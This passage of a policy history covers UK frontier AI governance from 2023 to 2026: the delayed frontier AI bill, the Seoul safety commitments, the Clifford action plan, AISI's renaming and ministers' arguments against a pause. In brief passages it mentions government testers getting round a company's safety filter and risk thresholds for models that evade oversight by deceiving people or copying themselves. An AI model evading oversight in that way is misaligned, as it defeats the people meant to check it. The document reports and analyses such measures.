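The King's Speech of 7 November did not include an AI bill. Two days later Donelan reported to the Commons on the summit and defended the omission. She told MPs that a British law would take about a year and that "we do not have a year to wait", because the next set of models would come out within six months. She also argued that ministers needed to understand the risks better before they "rush to legislate", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She accepted that Britain would eventually have to pass a law.

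Matt Rodda, Labour's spokesman, asked how the government would compel a new company with advanced capabilities to join a voluntary scheme, and whether anything could stop a company from ending its cooperation. He noted that the government's legislative programme included a bill on London's pedicabs but none on frontier AI. Labour wanted binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. Donelan repeated that a law would be slow and called the testing agreement "monumental", but she did not answer either of Rodda's questions. If the *Financial Times* was right, by 2026 Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, which is the kind of case his second question was about.

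Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, asked for a more modest measure, the duty on regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles. He urged Donelan to reconsider before the general election, so that other countries' laws did not set the rules for Britain. When she appeared before his committee on 13 December, he asked how a single-clause bill could stifle innovation. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just one aspect of AI, and confirmed that no bill would come in that session (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)).

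Clark had a good point about consistency, since ministers themselves had proposed the duty. But his clause would have had little effect on frontier developers, because it applied to regulators that mostly oversee the uses of AI. Rodda's binding rules were closer to what a government would need to stop a dangerous release, although he did not tell the Commons what they would contain. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member of the committee, complained in the December hearing that people kept calling for legislation but could not tell him what it should do.

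Donelan's comparison of a year with six months shows why the government needed to start testing at once, but not why it couldn't start on a bill at the same time. AISI could have examined the models of 2024 while Parliament debated a law for the models of 2025. If the government expects new models every six months and refuses to begin a year's work for that reason, the same reason will still apply six months later. Parliament can also move faster when ministers press it. It passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week, though Donelan wanted to avoid that kind of haste.

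Sunak called an early general election on 22 May 2024, less than seven months after the King's Speech, so a bill that took the year she estimated would probably have been lost. She could not have known this in November, and it was not the reason she gave.

Her other argument, that the government had to understand the risks before legislating, repeated Sunak's from October and fits awkwardly with the first. If dangerous models might arrive within six months, a law was urgent, but the year it would need in Parliament was irrelevant if a good law had to wait for a proper understanding of the technology. Donelan told the committee that AISI was already working in the meantime, while the European Union's new AI Office would need two or three years to become fully functional. She was right that AISI was faster, since it had already tested some existing models and demonstrated results at Bletchley.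 However, the EU was going to have legal powers over developers at the end of its wait.

### Accepting that binding rules would come

The government published its response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024. Ministers accepted that every country would eventually need mandatory measures for the most capable general-purpose models. This was a change from March 2023, when they had judged specific action on large language models premature. They set no date for introducing such measures, and first wanted evidence that voluntary measures were falling short and a targeted rule that would work better without holding back innovation too much.

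Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, used the concession on 21 February. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), he told Donelan that her own paper accepted the need for mandatory reporting of frontier AI everywhere, that the United States and the EU had already acted, and that she seemed to be waiting for a Labour government. The American rule was less secure than he implied, because it rested on an executive order by President Joe Biden, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

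Under the conditions in the February response, voluntary testing also had to provide evidence of whether the voluntary approach was working. Parliament struggled to obtain that evidence. On 17 April Clark asked Donelan whether developers had given AISI the new models they were about to release, as agreed at Bletchley, and whether any developer had changed a model at AISI's request. She replied that AISI was testing models before and after release but that the details were commercially sensitive. Where AISI found risks, she said, "we expect relevant action to be taken", and the government was committed to holding developers to account, though she did not say how (Streetguide's *AI* (2024)). She also told MPs that the February response had been clear that "we will legislate". Her answers did not show whether the voluntary scheme had yet made any model safer.

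### The promise made at Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and announced on the first day that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu. The agreement thus included a Chinese developer and its American competitors, which was not an aim of the Bletchley testing deal. More companies had signed by February 2025.

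Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models and at what threshold a risk would become intolerable. It also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that threshold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. This conditional halt is the closest thing to a pause that a British government has sponsored. Bengio, whose interim report on AI risks appeared in time for the summit, welcomed the commitment to halt.

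The promise covers development as well as release, so it goes further than the Bletchley agreement. Donelan described it more narrowly, saying that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" (UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Under her version, a signatory could keep training a model that it considered too dangerous to release.

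On 22 May, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. Their examples were a model that gave meaningful help to someone trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China attended but did not sign. The signatories were to bring proposals to the French summit in February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts that France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit. Governments did not agree on shared thresholds there, so the companies' own thresholds were the only ones in place.

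### A model near its threshold

To see how the Seoul commitments would work in practice, suppose an American signatory is about to finish a new model that it worries could help people make biological weapons.

The signatories agreed to take account of the views of governments and other outsiders, but as the law firm Freshfields pointed out, each published framework gives the level of risk that the company itself judges intolerable. One company considers a model too dangerous if it at least doubles the chance that a person without specialist training can plan a key step correctly.

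The company also runs the test, giving the task to 80 volunteers, half of them with access to the model. Four of the 40 without it succeed, compared with seven of the 40 with it, so the success rate rises from 10 per cent to 17.5 per cent, which is less than double. With so few people, chance could account for the whole difference, or the model's true effect could be well above the threshold. The commitments let the company decide how to respond. A cautious company would repeat the trial with more volunteers or treat the threshold as crossed, but one with a competitor about to launch could truthfully report that the measured result was below its limit.

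Suppose the company is cautious and adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its answers. It then invites AISI to test the model, and AISI's experts find a way round the filter in two days and tell the company. The company can delay the launch to fix the weakness, or it can argue that anyone skilled enough to get round the filter would not need the model's help. It has promised not to release the model, and to stop developing it, if it concludes that no safeguard will keep the risk below its threshold. But the model would already exist by then, so stopping development could only mean training it no further, and someone could still steal the weights.

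Britain could not enforce the Seoul commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described them as voluntary, and no British law gave them effect. If a company launched a model against AISI's advice, ministers could criticise it publicly and stop buying its products. Regulators could act if the company broke existing law, for example by mishandling personal data, but they could not order it to withdraw a model for passing a danger threshold, whether the threshold was the company's or AISI's. The company could also rewrite its framework to raise its own threshold the week before the launch.

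### How the promises have fared

The companies have done better at publishing frameworks, as they promised, than at preserving their commitment to stop. Most of the large American signatories had published frameworks by the French summit, although xAI's was still a draft. These documents have been useful because they give outsiders a written standard to compare a company's conduct with, which hardly any developer had before 2023.

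Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 showed how much discretion the commitments left companies. Google released the model weeks before publishing a report on its safety. *Time* magazine reported that August that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and that Google had given AISI the model only after its release. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The timing of AISI's access, at least, is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley agreement, which was meant to have models tested before release.

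Some companies have also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to remain more protective than that developer. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to popularise the conditional halt, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

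Like Tugendhat's 2023 argument about rival states, the reasoning is that a careful developer that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one. This is a serious concern for a single company. The Seoul commitments were meant to address it by having competitors make the same promise on the same day. They could only partly do so, because each company chose its own threshold and none could be sure that the others would stop at theirs. A shared threshold would have given more assurance, but the countries at Seoul never agreed on one.

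Companies have still held models back since then. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 came nine months after it weakened its pledge, so a company may slow down without a firm promise to do so. Anthropic set the length of the delay itself, and British ministers had no legal power to extend it.

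## Growth first under Starmer, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but its first big AI project was about growth. That month the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Matt Clifford to write an AI plan for the government, according to UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Clifford had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science for the state.

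The UK government published Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025, and replied the same day in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025). It agreed to 47 recommendations in full and two in part. For the remaining one, on copyright, it pointed to a consultation it had already launched.

### What Clifford recommended

Clifford began with the computing power, data, skilled people and helpful regulators that AI developers need. He wanted the AI Research Resource, a group of public computers for researchers and small companies, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He also proposed AI Growth Zones, where companies building data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for the first zone. They wanted a private partner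 to build a data centre there with 100 megawatts of capacity, later rising to 500.

Nineteen of the 50 recommendations were about getting public services and businesses to use AI. The last and most ambitious was to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in companies and form joint ventures so that Britain had "national champions" at the frontier. Clifford thought the leading firms were too far ahead for the market alone to produce a challenger, and he modelled the unit on Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s.

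Clifford presented all this as a bet in which investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still gain from its data centres and trained workers. If progress continued, owning a stake in advanced AI could decide whether Britain helped to shape the technology. This is good reasoning for an investor, who can lose only the money, but it leaves out the possibility that progress continues and the systems become dangerous, a danger that was the subject of a summit Clifford had worked on little more than a year earlier. In that case, Britain would have helped to speed up the race.

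He did include safety, asking ministers to keep expanding AISI, which he described as the first institute of its kind to test frontier models before release, and to say quickly how they would regulate such models. He added that any regulation should treat preserving the trust and collaboration AISI had built up as a top priority. Companies would probably trust AISI less if it could block their products, so this advice favoured a mild law. Ministers replied that they would consult on legislation for the most powerful models and that they intended to make AISI a statutory body. They missed their delivery date of spring 2025.

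Clifford was bolder about removing obstacles. He wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had helped AI innovation. If that failed, he said, ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and the legal power to license trial products despite other regulators' rules. He proposed no new legal powers to slow AI down.

### What would conflict with a pause

Most of the plan could have gone ahead during a pause on training frontier models. A hospital can keep using AI to read chest X-rays without a more powerful general-purpose model, and training courses and public data sets don't need one either. AISI would have benefited from a pause because its researchers would have had more time with each model.

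A pause would conflict most clearly with the work of the Sovereign AI unit. Clifford wanted frontier research and development to take place in Britain, and a pause would stop much of it. A compute cap would harm the unit less, because the unit could still back smaller, specialised models. One of its early projects was to give computing time to a University of Cambridge model that simulates materials.

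A pause would do some harm to the Growth Zones. It would stop companies from using data centres to train new models, but not from using them to run finished models for customers. But investors who no longer expected larger models might build less.

For the public computers, much depends on the level of the cap. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic gives their capacity in 2025 as 21 exaFLOPs, or 21 billion billion operations per second, with a target of 420 for 2030. Suppose one training run used the whole of the 2025 capacity at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, a plausible rate for a large run. It would reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union imposes extra duties, in

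10²⁵ ÷ (21 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 1.2 million seconds,

or about 14 days. At the 2030 target it would take less than 17 hours. A cap at 10²⁵ would therefore restrict what the government could do with its own machines, although in practice researchers share them and no single project is likely to get them all. A much higher cap, aimed only at the largest commercial models, might never affect them. Clifford noted that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 10,000-fold in five years, and he expected similar growth by 2029. His twentyfold target for the public machines would leave them far behind.

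### Paris, and a new name for AISI

On 11 February 2025, a month after the plan appeared, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. China signed, but Britain and the United States did not (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

The declaration did not propose a pause, so Britain was not rejecting one by not signing. Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). In July, Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons in a letter answering a peer's question. She pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

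Taken at face value, the British complaint was that the declaration was too weak. Vice-President JD Vance, by contrast, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and the Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had apparently refused to sign for opposite reasons. A Downing Street spokesman denied that the British decision had anything to do with Washington.

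Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Neither the spokesman nor Twycross identified a sentence that Britain rejected or offered wording it would have preferred. Britain could also have signed and said publicly what was missing. Ministers' stated reasons do not fully explain the refusal, though this does not prove that they were trying to please President Trump.

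In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the decision damaged Britain's standing. It also made Britain a less obvious go-between for the United States and China, because Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris statement, while China signed it. Britain had persuaded both countries to sign the same text at Bletchley, and any joint pause would require them to do so again.

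Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but it also lists several changes. The institute would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, such as making child sexual abuse images. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

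Birtwistle and other experts objected, and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported their worry that ministers were turning from safety to national security. Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department would continue to work on bias through other programmes, and that AISI would take a leading role in testing models, including open ones, wherever they came from. He added that the government could not ignore the warning in Yoshua Bengio's international report on AI safety that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

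The letter should reassure people who worry mainly about losing control of AI, since AISI would keep studying that risk, though people worried about discrimination had better reason to complain. But the new name gave AISI no new power over developers.

### The agreement with the United States

Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments say they intend to build AI infrastructure together, promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". The text creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either side can leave, giving 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on a date.

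The two governments also agreed that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would work on measurement, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes this as strengthening and refocusing the partnership. According to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026), companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure.

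The agreement would not prevent Parliament from legislating for a pause. The joint work on measurement might help, because two governments that test models in the same way could more easily agree on a danger threshold. But the agreement made a pause politically harder to propose, because a minister would now have to explain how it fitted a "pro-innovation" framework agreed with the country where most of the developers are based. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* said that the deal could influence how British law and regulation evolve.

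Washington suspended the technology deal within three months. The deal was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade agreement, and American officials were unhappy with Britain's online safety rules, food standards and digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American technology companies. British ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports the British side as saying that the Americans had demanded concessions outside the technology partnership. Talks had resumed by February 2026, but Kirkwood wrote in October that the deal had only partly revived.

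### The plan after a year

On 29 January 2026 ministers announced that they had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists five Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, the North East, Lanarkshire, and north and south Wales. Ministers credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The government had switched on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and committed £2 billion to the twentyfold expansion. Sovereign AI would have up to £500 million. AISI had received £240 million in the 2025 spending review and had tested 30 frontier models, and it employed over 100 researchers.

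The score of 38 came from the government's own dashboard, and the industry body techUK wrote only that ministers had "marked" those commitments as met (*Delivery must now be the focus*, 2026). Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, complained in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that the government was measuring activity when it should be looking for economic gains. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calculated that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

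Those recommendations were mostly meant to help products reach the market, so meeting all of them would not have restrained a frontier developer. In the report, ministers described AISI's research and new "sandboxes", where companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision. They did not mention the law on powerful models that they had promised to consult on a year earlier, and that omission is more relevant to a pause than the recommendations are.

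In his foreword, Starmer promised to go "further and faster". Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, was more realistic about competing on data centres. "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China," she said that week, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. She still wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

### Kendall's case against a pause

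On 28 April 2026 Kendall attacked the idea of a pause more strongly than any minister before her. In a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, she said that people, some of them in Parliament, were calling to "Pause AI". She said this would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, argued that a pause would signal to inventors and investors that Britain was closed to new ideas, and would leave other countries to exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. She saw the real choice as between shaping AI and being at its mercy.

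This is a reasonable objection to Britain stopping alone, but she did not consider a pause that other countries joined. Her remark that the choice was not between a world with AI and one without it was also not an argument against a pause on frontier training, which would leave existing AI in use.

Earlier in the speech, Kendall had given her audience a good reason to want more time when she said that the capabilities of AI models were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. She did not say what measure this was based on, though researchers often use such figures for the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. If the trend continued, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what took software engineers weeks. Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase in a year, compared with a nearly threefold increase at the earlier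 rate. Donelan had told MPs in 2023 that a law would take about a year, so by Kendall's figures models could become eight times as capable while Parliament debated one.

Kendall concluded from this speed that Britain needed more control over the technology and should get it by building more. A government expecting such rapid change could equally have decided to start legislating at once, or to ask its allies to slow down together.

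### Does building AI bring influence?

The government's best argument is that companies will develop frontier AI whether or not Britain takes part, and that those companies and the governments of the countries where they work will make the most important safety decisions. A country without an AI industry has few experts who understand the models, few companies within reach of its laws, and little that other governments need. By this reasoning, if Britain stopped alone, it would lose what influence it had, and development would continue elsewhere.

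Clifford had made much of this case in January 2025, when he wrote that Britain should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". Kendall added the idea of a "keystone", a partner that others could not do without. She pointed out that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. Britain could not match them, so she wanted it to specialise, particularly in chips and testing. Kendall (2026) argued for greater national capability in AI when she launched the Sovereign AI fund on 16 April. By the end of that month the fund had invested in two companies: Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a leading scientist from DeepMind. Kendall returned to the keystone argument at London Tech Week in June.

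AISI is the best evidence for Kendall's view. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find unknown weaknesses in software, AISI tested and confirmed the claim. She said many countries wanted to work with Britain on such problems. AISI had recruited people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which would have been harder in a country with no AI companies. A government considering a pause would need their expertise to decide when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

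But AISI's influence comes from what its staff know, and owning shares in AI companies or hosting their data centres would add little to that. Its influence also has limits, since Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model five months after the Mythos tests.

A product that is hard to replace can give a country a different kind of power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and the Netherlands has used export licences to keep some of them from China. Britain would need a product as hard to replace, and ministers willing to withhold it. Kendall hoped that British firms could win 5 per cent of the market for AI chips, which would bring in about $50 billion a year by the early 2030s. That would be very good for the economy, but customers can usually replace a supplier with such a small share.

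Critics doubt that a government which depends on AI companies for growth will ever use its influence to restrain them. *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (Fattahi, 2025) cites the suspended agreement as evidence that Britain's strategy of courting American investment while keeping its regulatory independence is fragile. The £31 billion that companies announced alongside the deal is about 60 times the budget of the government's own Sovereign AI.

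There are signs of this dependence. Ministers announced AISI's new name and a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release, which quotes Amodei alongside Kyle. Britain was therefore seeking growth from a company whose models it also had to test. In the days before Burnham took office in summer 2026, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026) reported that in August, after Trump threatened tariffs of 100 per cent, Britain indicated that it might reconsider the digital services tax it had refused to give up in December.

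The tax dispute offers evidence for both sides. In December 2025 ministers let the United States suspend a deal they valued rather than give way, so the prospect of investment did not make them abandon every rule that American companies disliked. They softened only when Trump threatened British trade in general, and that pressure came from a government, not from investors. The investments of 2025 make it harder to change course, but they cannot explain the original opposition to a pause, since Tugendhat had argued against one two years earlier.

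That expense might fall with time. Investors have the most power over a government before they build, because afterwards they cannot move what they built. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". AI companies keep more of their power than a mine owner would, since chips go out of date within a few years and a company can refuse to replace them. Even so, a government has its best chance to attach safety conditions when it is handing out something valuable, such as land, electricity or public money.

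Clifford wanted Sovereign AI to secure both a share of companies' profits and influence over how they governed frontier AI in return for its help. In their response, ministers listed what the unit would offer, including data, computing power, help with recruitment and contacts in the security services, but they did not say what influence they would ask for. They could have required companies in Growth Zones to report large training runs, or made Sovereign AI's funding conditional on companies giving AISI access to new models before release.

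## The promised frontier AI bill, 2024 to 2026

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, which Computer Weekly quoted, Labour promised to impose safety conditions through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers postponed the bill several times and had still not introduced it by autumn 2026.

### Kyle's plan

Peter Kyle had described parts of the plan while in opposition. In February 2024 he said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their testing data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's briefing *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. He also wanted to put AISI on "a statutory footing", the newsletter Transformer reported the day after the election. In November, as Technology Secretary, he told a *Financial Times* conference that he would legislate within a year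 to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body.

Making the agreements binding would deal with companies that stopped cooperating, while making AISI independent would protect it from ministers. AISI is part of the government, so ministers can give it different work or close it without passing a law. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned in a debate on 4 June 2026 that a future government with Trump's view of AI governance could do so overnight (Hansard, 2026). He had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, but it was unsuccessful in the ballot for debating time. Independence might also make AISI more willing to criticise a company whose investment ministers wanted, but it would not give AISI any authority over that company.

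The new government's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, was vaguer than Kyle had been. The King said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" developers of the most powerful models. *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the official text, gives the titles of planned bills in brackets, such as the Employment Rights Bill, but gives no title for an AI bill. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected a bill similar to the EU's AI Act. Bird & Bird found nothing about the law's likely contents in the government's briefing notes.

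Nine days later, Kyle said the government remained committed to AI legislation. The science minister, Lord Vallance, said the same the following summer, as PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* noted when Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025.

### From a short bill to no bill

Ministers originally planned a short bill requiring companies to submit large language models to AISI for testing. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who campaigns for AI legislation, wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that a draft was due at the end of 2024. In early 2025 City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported, citing three Labour sources, that the bill would not appear before the summer. Ministers were now wary of discouraging investment, particularly by American technology companies.

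Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* also attributed the delay to fear of a backlash from the Trump administration, and said sources disagreed about whether a draft existed. These articles largely retold a story in *The Guardian*, so they do not independently confirm it. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, took the story seriously enough to raise concerns in March, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

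In public, ministers said the proposals needed more work. On 29 April Vallance told peers that the government was "continuing to refine" them to make them proportionate and to "incentivise investment and innovation" (Hansard, 2025). He promised to hold a consultation later that year. The public and reported reasons overlap, since a minister who wants a law to attract investment has to consider what American companies will accept, even if nobody in Washington asks him to.

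In June 2025 ministers dropped the short bill. Kyle said he would introduce a "comprehensive" one in the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety (TechMarketView, 2025). Tech Monitor reported that sources had told *The Guardian* the session might not open until May 2026, which would mean a delay of about a year. This time the minister himself explained the delay by saying he wanted a wider bill.

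The copyright dispute is about AI companies training their models on books, music and journalism without permission or payment. Peers had used a data bill to press for protection against this. On 2 June they defeated the government by 242 votes to 116 on an amendment from Baroness Kidron calling for a draft bill on AI and copyright, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The Lords eventually gave way, but ministers could expect the same fight over any AI bill they introduced.

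That was a political reason to deal with copyright and safety together, but there was little practical need, because AISI can test whether a model helps people make weapons without knowing which copyrighted works it was trained on. Combining the two subjects delayed a fairly simple testing law until a much harder dispute could be settled. In July 2026 a minister told peers that neither the creative industries nor the technology industry had supported the government's earlier copyright proposals, and that work on a new approach would continue "over the summer and beyond" (UK Parliament's record of the exchange).

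The consultation Vallance had promised for 2025 did not appear that year either. On 17 November Holmes asked when it would. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, replied that she could not confirm the timing of a bill and would keep Parliament updated on "any consultations", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). When the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones pressed her, she said it would be premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation before the copyright discussions finished.

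Narayan gave a more general answer on 19 January 2026, in a written reply published by UK Parliament, saying that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions". Ministers of all parties say this, and it is reasonable when nobody has promised a bill, but Labour had promised this one to voters and Parliament, and Kyle had named the session.

Some supporters of the bill blamed a crowded agenda. In December 2025, a Labour signatory of an open letter calling for a superintelligence ban wrote in LabourList that the issue had moved too slowly "because of competing priorities" (*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*). A lack of parliamentary time can delay a bill, but it would not have stopped ministers from publishing a consultation.

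### The King's Speech of 2026

The King did not mention AI in his speech to Parliament on 13 May 2026. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which contains the official text and briefing notes, lists 37 bills, including three drafts, and none is on frontier AI. In 2023 Labour's Matt Rodda had criticised the Conservatives for legislating on pedicabs but not on frontier AI. In 2026 Labour also left out a frontier AI bill, while including draft bills on taxis and ticket touts.

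Ministers did plan to change some rules for AI through the Regulating for Growth Bill. It would let them temporarily relax existing laws so that companies could test new products, including AI services that span several sectors. If a trial succeeded, the change could quickly become permanent. The bill would also strengthen the duty of certain regulators to consider economic growth. According to the briefing notes, the trials would have safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights, and the bill "is not about deregulation". Clement-Jones feared that it would give ministers too much power to set laws aside.

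These trials could be useful, and the plan would not have prevented a separate law on frontier developers. The government had promised to regulate those developers, but after two years it had no bill to do so, though it did have one to loosen the rules for some AI products.

In the Lords debate on 4 June, the Labour peer Lord Watson asked why ministers had dropped the pledge, and Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lloyd did not answer them in her speech, so the Conservative Lord Harper asked again before she finished. She replied that AI was a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understood the risks in their own sectors. She did not mention the United States, copyright or a shortage of time. She defended the current policy but did not explain the change, because AI was already a general-purpose technology when Labour made the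 promise.

By then, fear of Trump was also a weaker excuse for delaying the bill. That week he had issued an order on government vetting of powerful models before release. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, described the vetting as compulsory, while Lord Taylor, who sits without a party, described it as voluntary. American companies might still have objected to a second set of tests in Britain, but ministers could now have presented a British testing law as a counterpart to an American policy. If fear of Trump had been the main obstacle, this was a good time to revive the bill, but Lloyd did not try to.

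The government could introduce an AI bill without waiting for the next King's Speech, which Mondaq does not expect before late 2027. The King ended the list of bills in May with the customary words "Other measures will be laid before you", which leave ministers free to add bills during the session. In August 2026, under Burnham, Narayan said that legislation could still follow.

### A duty to submit to testing and a power to halt

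Ministers never published a draft of the frontier AI bill, so the evidence about its contents comes from their public statements and what sources told journalists. Vallance gave the clearest account of its scope in April 2025. He said it would look at artificial general intelligence and "new, cutting-edge AI", and leave alone anything that existing regulators could handle. The main duty the press reported was for companies to submit models to AISI for testing. None of these accounts includes a power for the state to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

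Food safety law shows why the difference matters. Restaurants must let inspectors into their kitchens, but that duty alone doesn't allow inspectors to close a dirty one. Parliament therefore gave inspectors a separate power to shut a kitchen immediately if they find an imminent risk to health. They must apply to a court within three days to keep it shut. The law specifies how serious the danger must be, who can act, who checks the decision and how the owner can reopen.

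The AI bill, as reported, would legally require developers to hand over their models for testing, but it would not let the government block a release. Even if AISI warned a developer that its model helped people make biological weapons, the developer could still legally release it. Ministers could add a power to block such releases, but they would have to define what counted as too dangerous and decide who would judge it.

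A testing duty would still have been useful. Under a law covering every frontier model on sale in Britain, Anthropic would have had to submit its latest model, which Mondaq named as Claude Mythos 5.1, delay its British launch or break the law, rather than simply withhold the model from testing. Testing would also have given AISI evidence to show ministers, who could have warned the public or stopped government departments from using the model.

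A duty to test before release can also cause a short delay. If Parliament gave AISI 30 days to examine each model and banned release during that time, every launch would wait for up to 30 days, even for harmless models. After that, the company could release the model regardless of what AISI had found.

Neither the test nor the delay would stop training. Stopping it would require a power to order a stop and either advance reports of large training runs or early access for AISI, but Kyle did not announce these measures.

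Before the election, Labour planned to put companies' voluntary safety commitments on a statutory footing, according to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*. Ministers were probably not planning a legal halt, because the requirement Labour described was for developers to release their safety data. But if the law had covered everything companies promised at Seoul, it would have included their conditional halt, and a court could have ordered a company to keep that promise. Parliament would also have had to stop companies from raising their thresholds whenever the promise became inconvenient.

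Tarassenko's proposal came closer to a pause. He wanted an independent AISI to advise on whether AI designed by other AI was safe to use or "should be banned in the UK". Ministers could then act through "Henry VIII powers", which let them change Acts of Parliament without passing a new one. Ministers would make the final decision, so AISI's independence would matter only if they took its advice.

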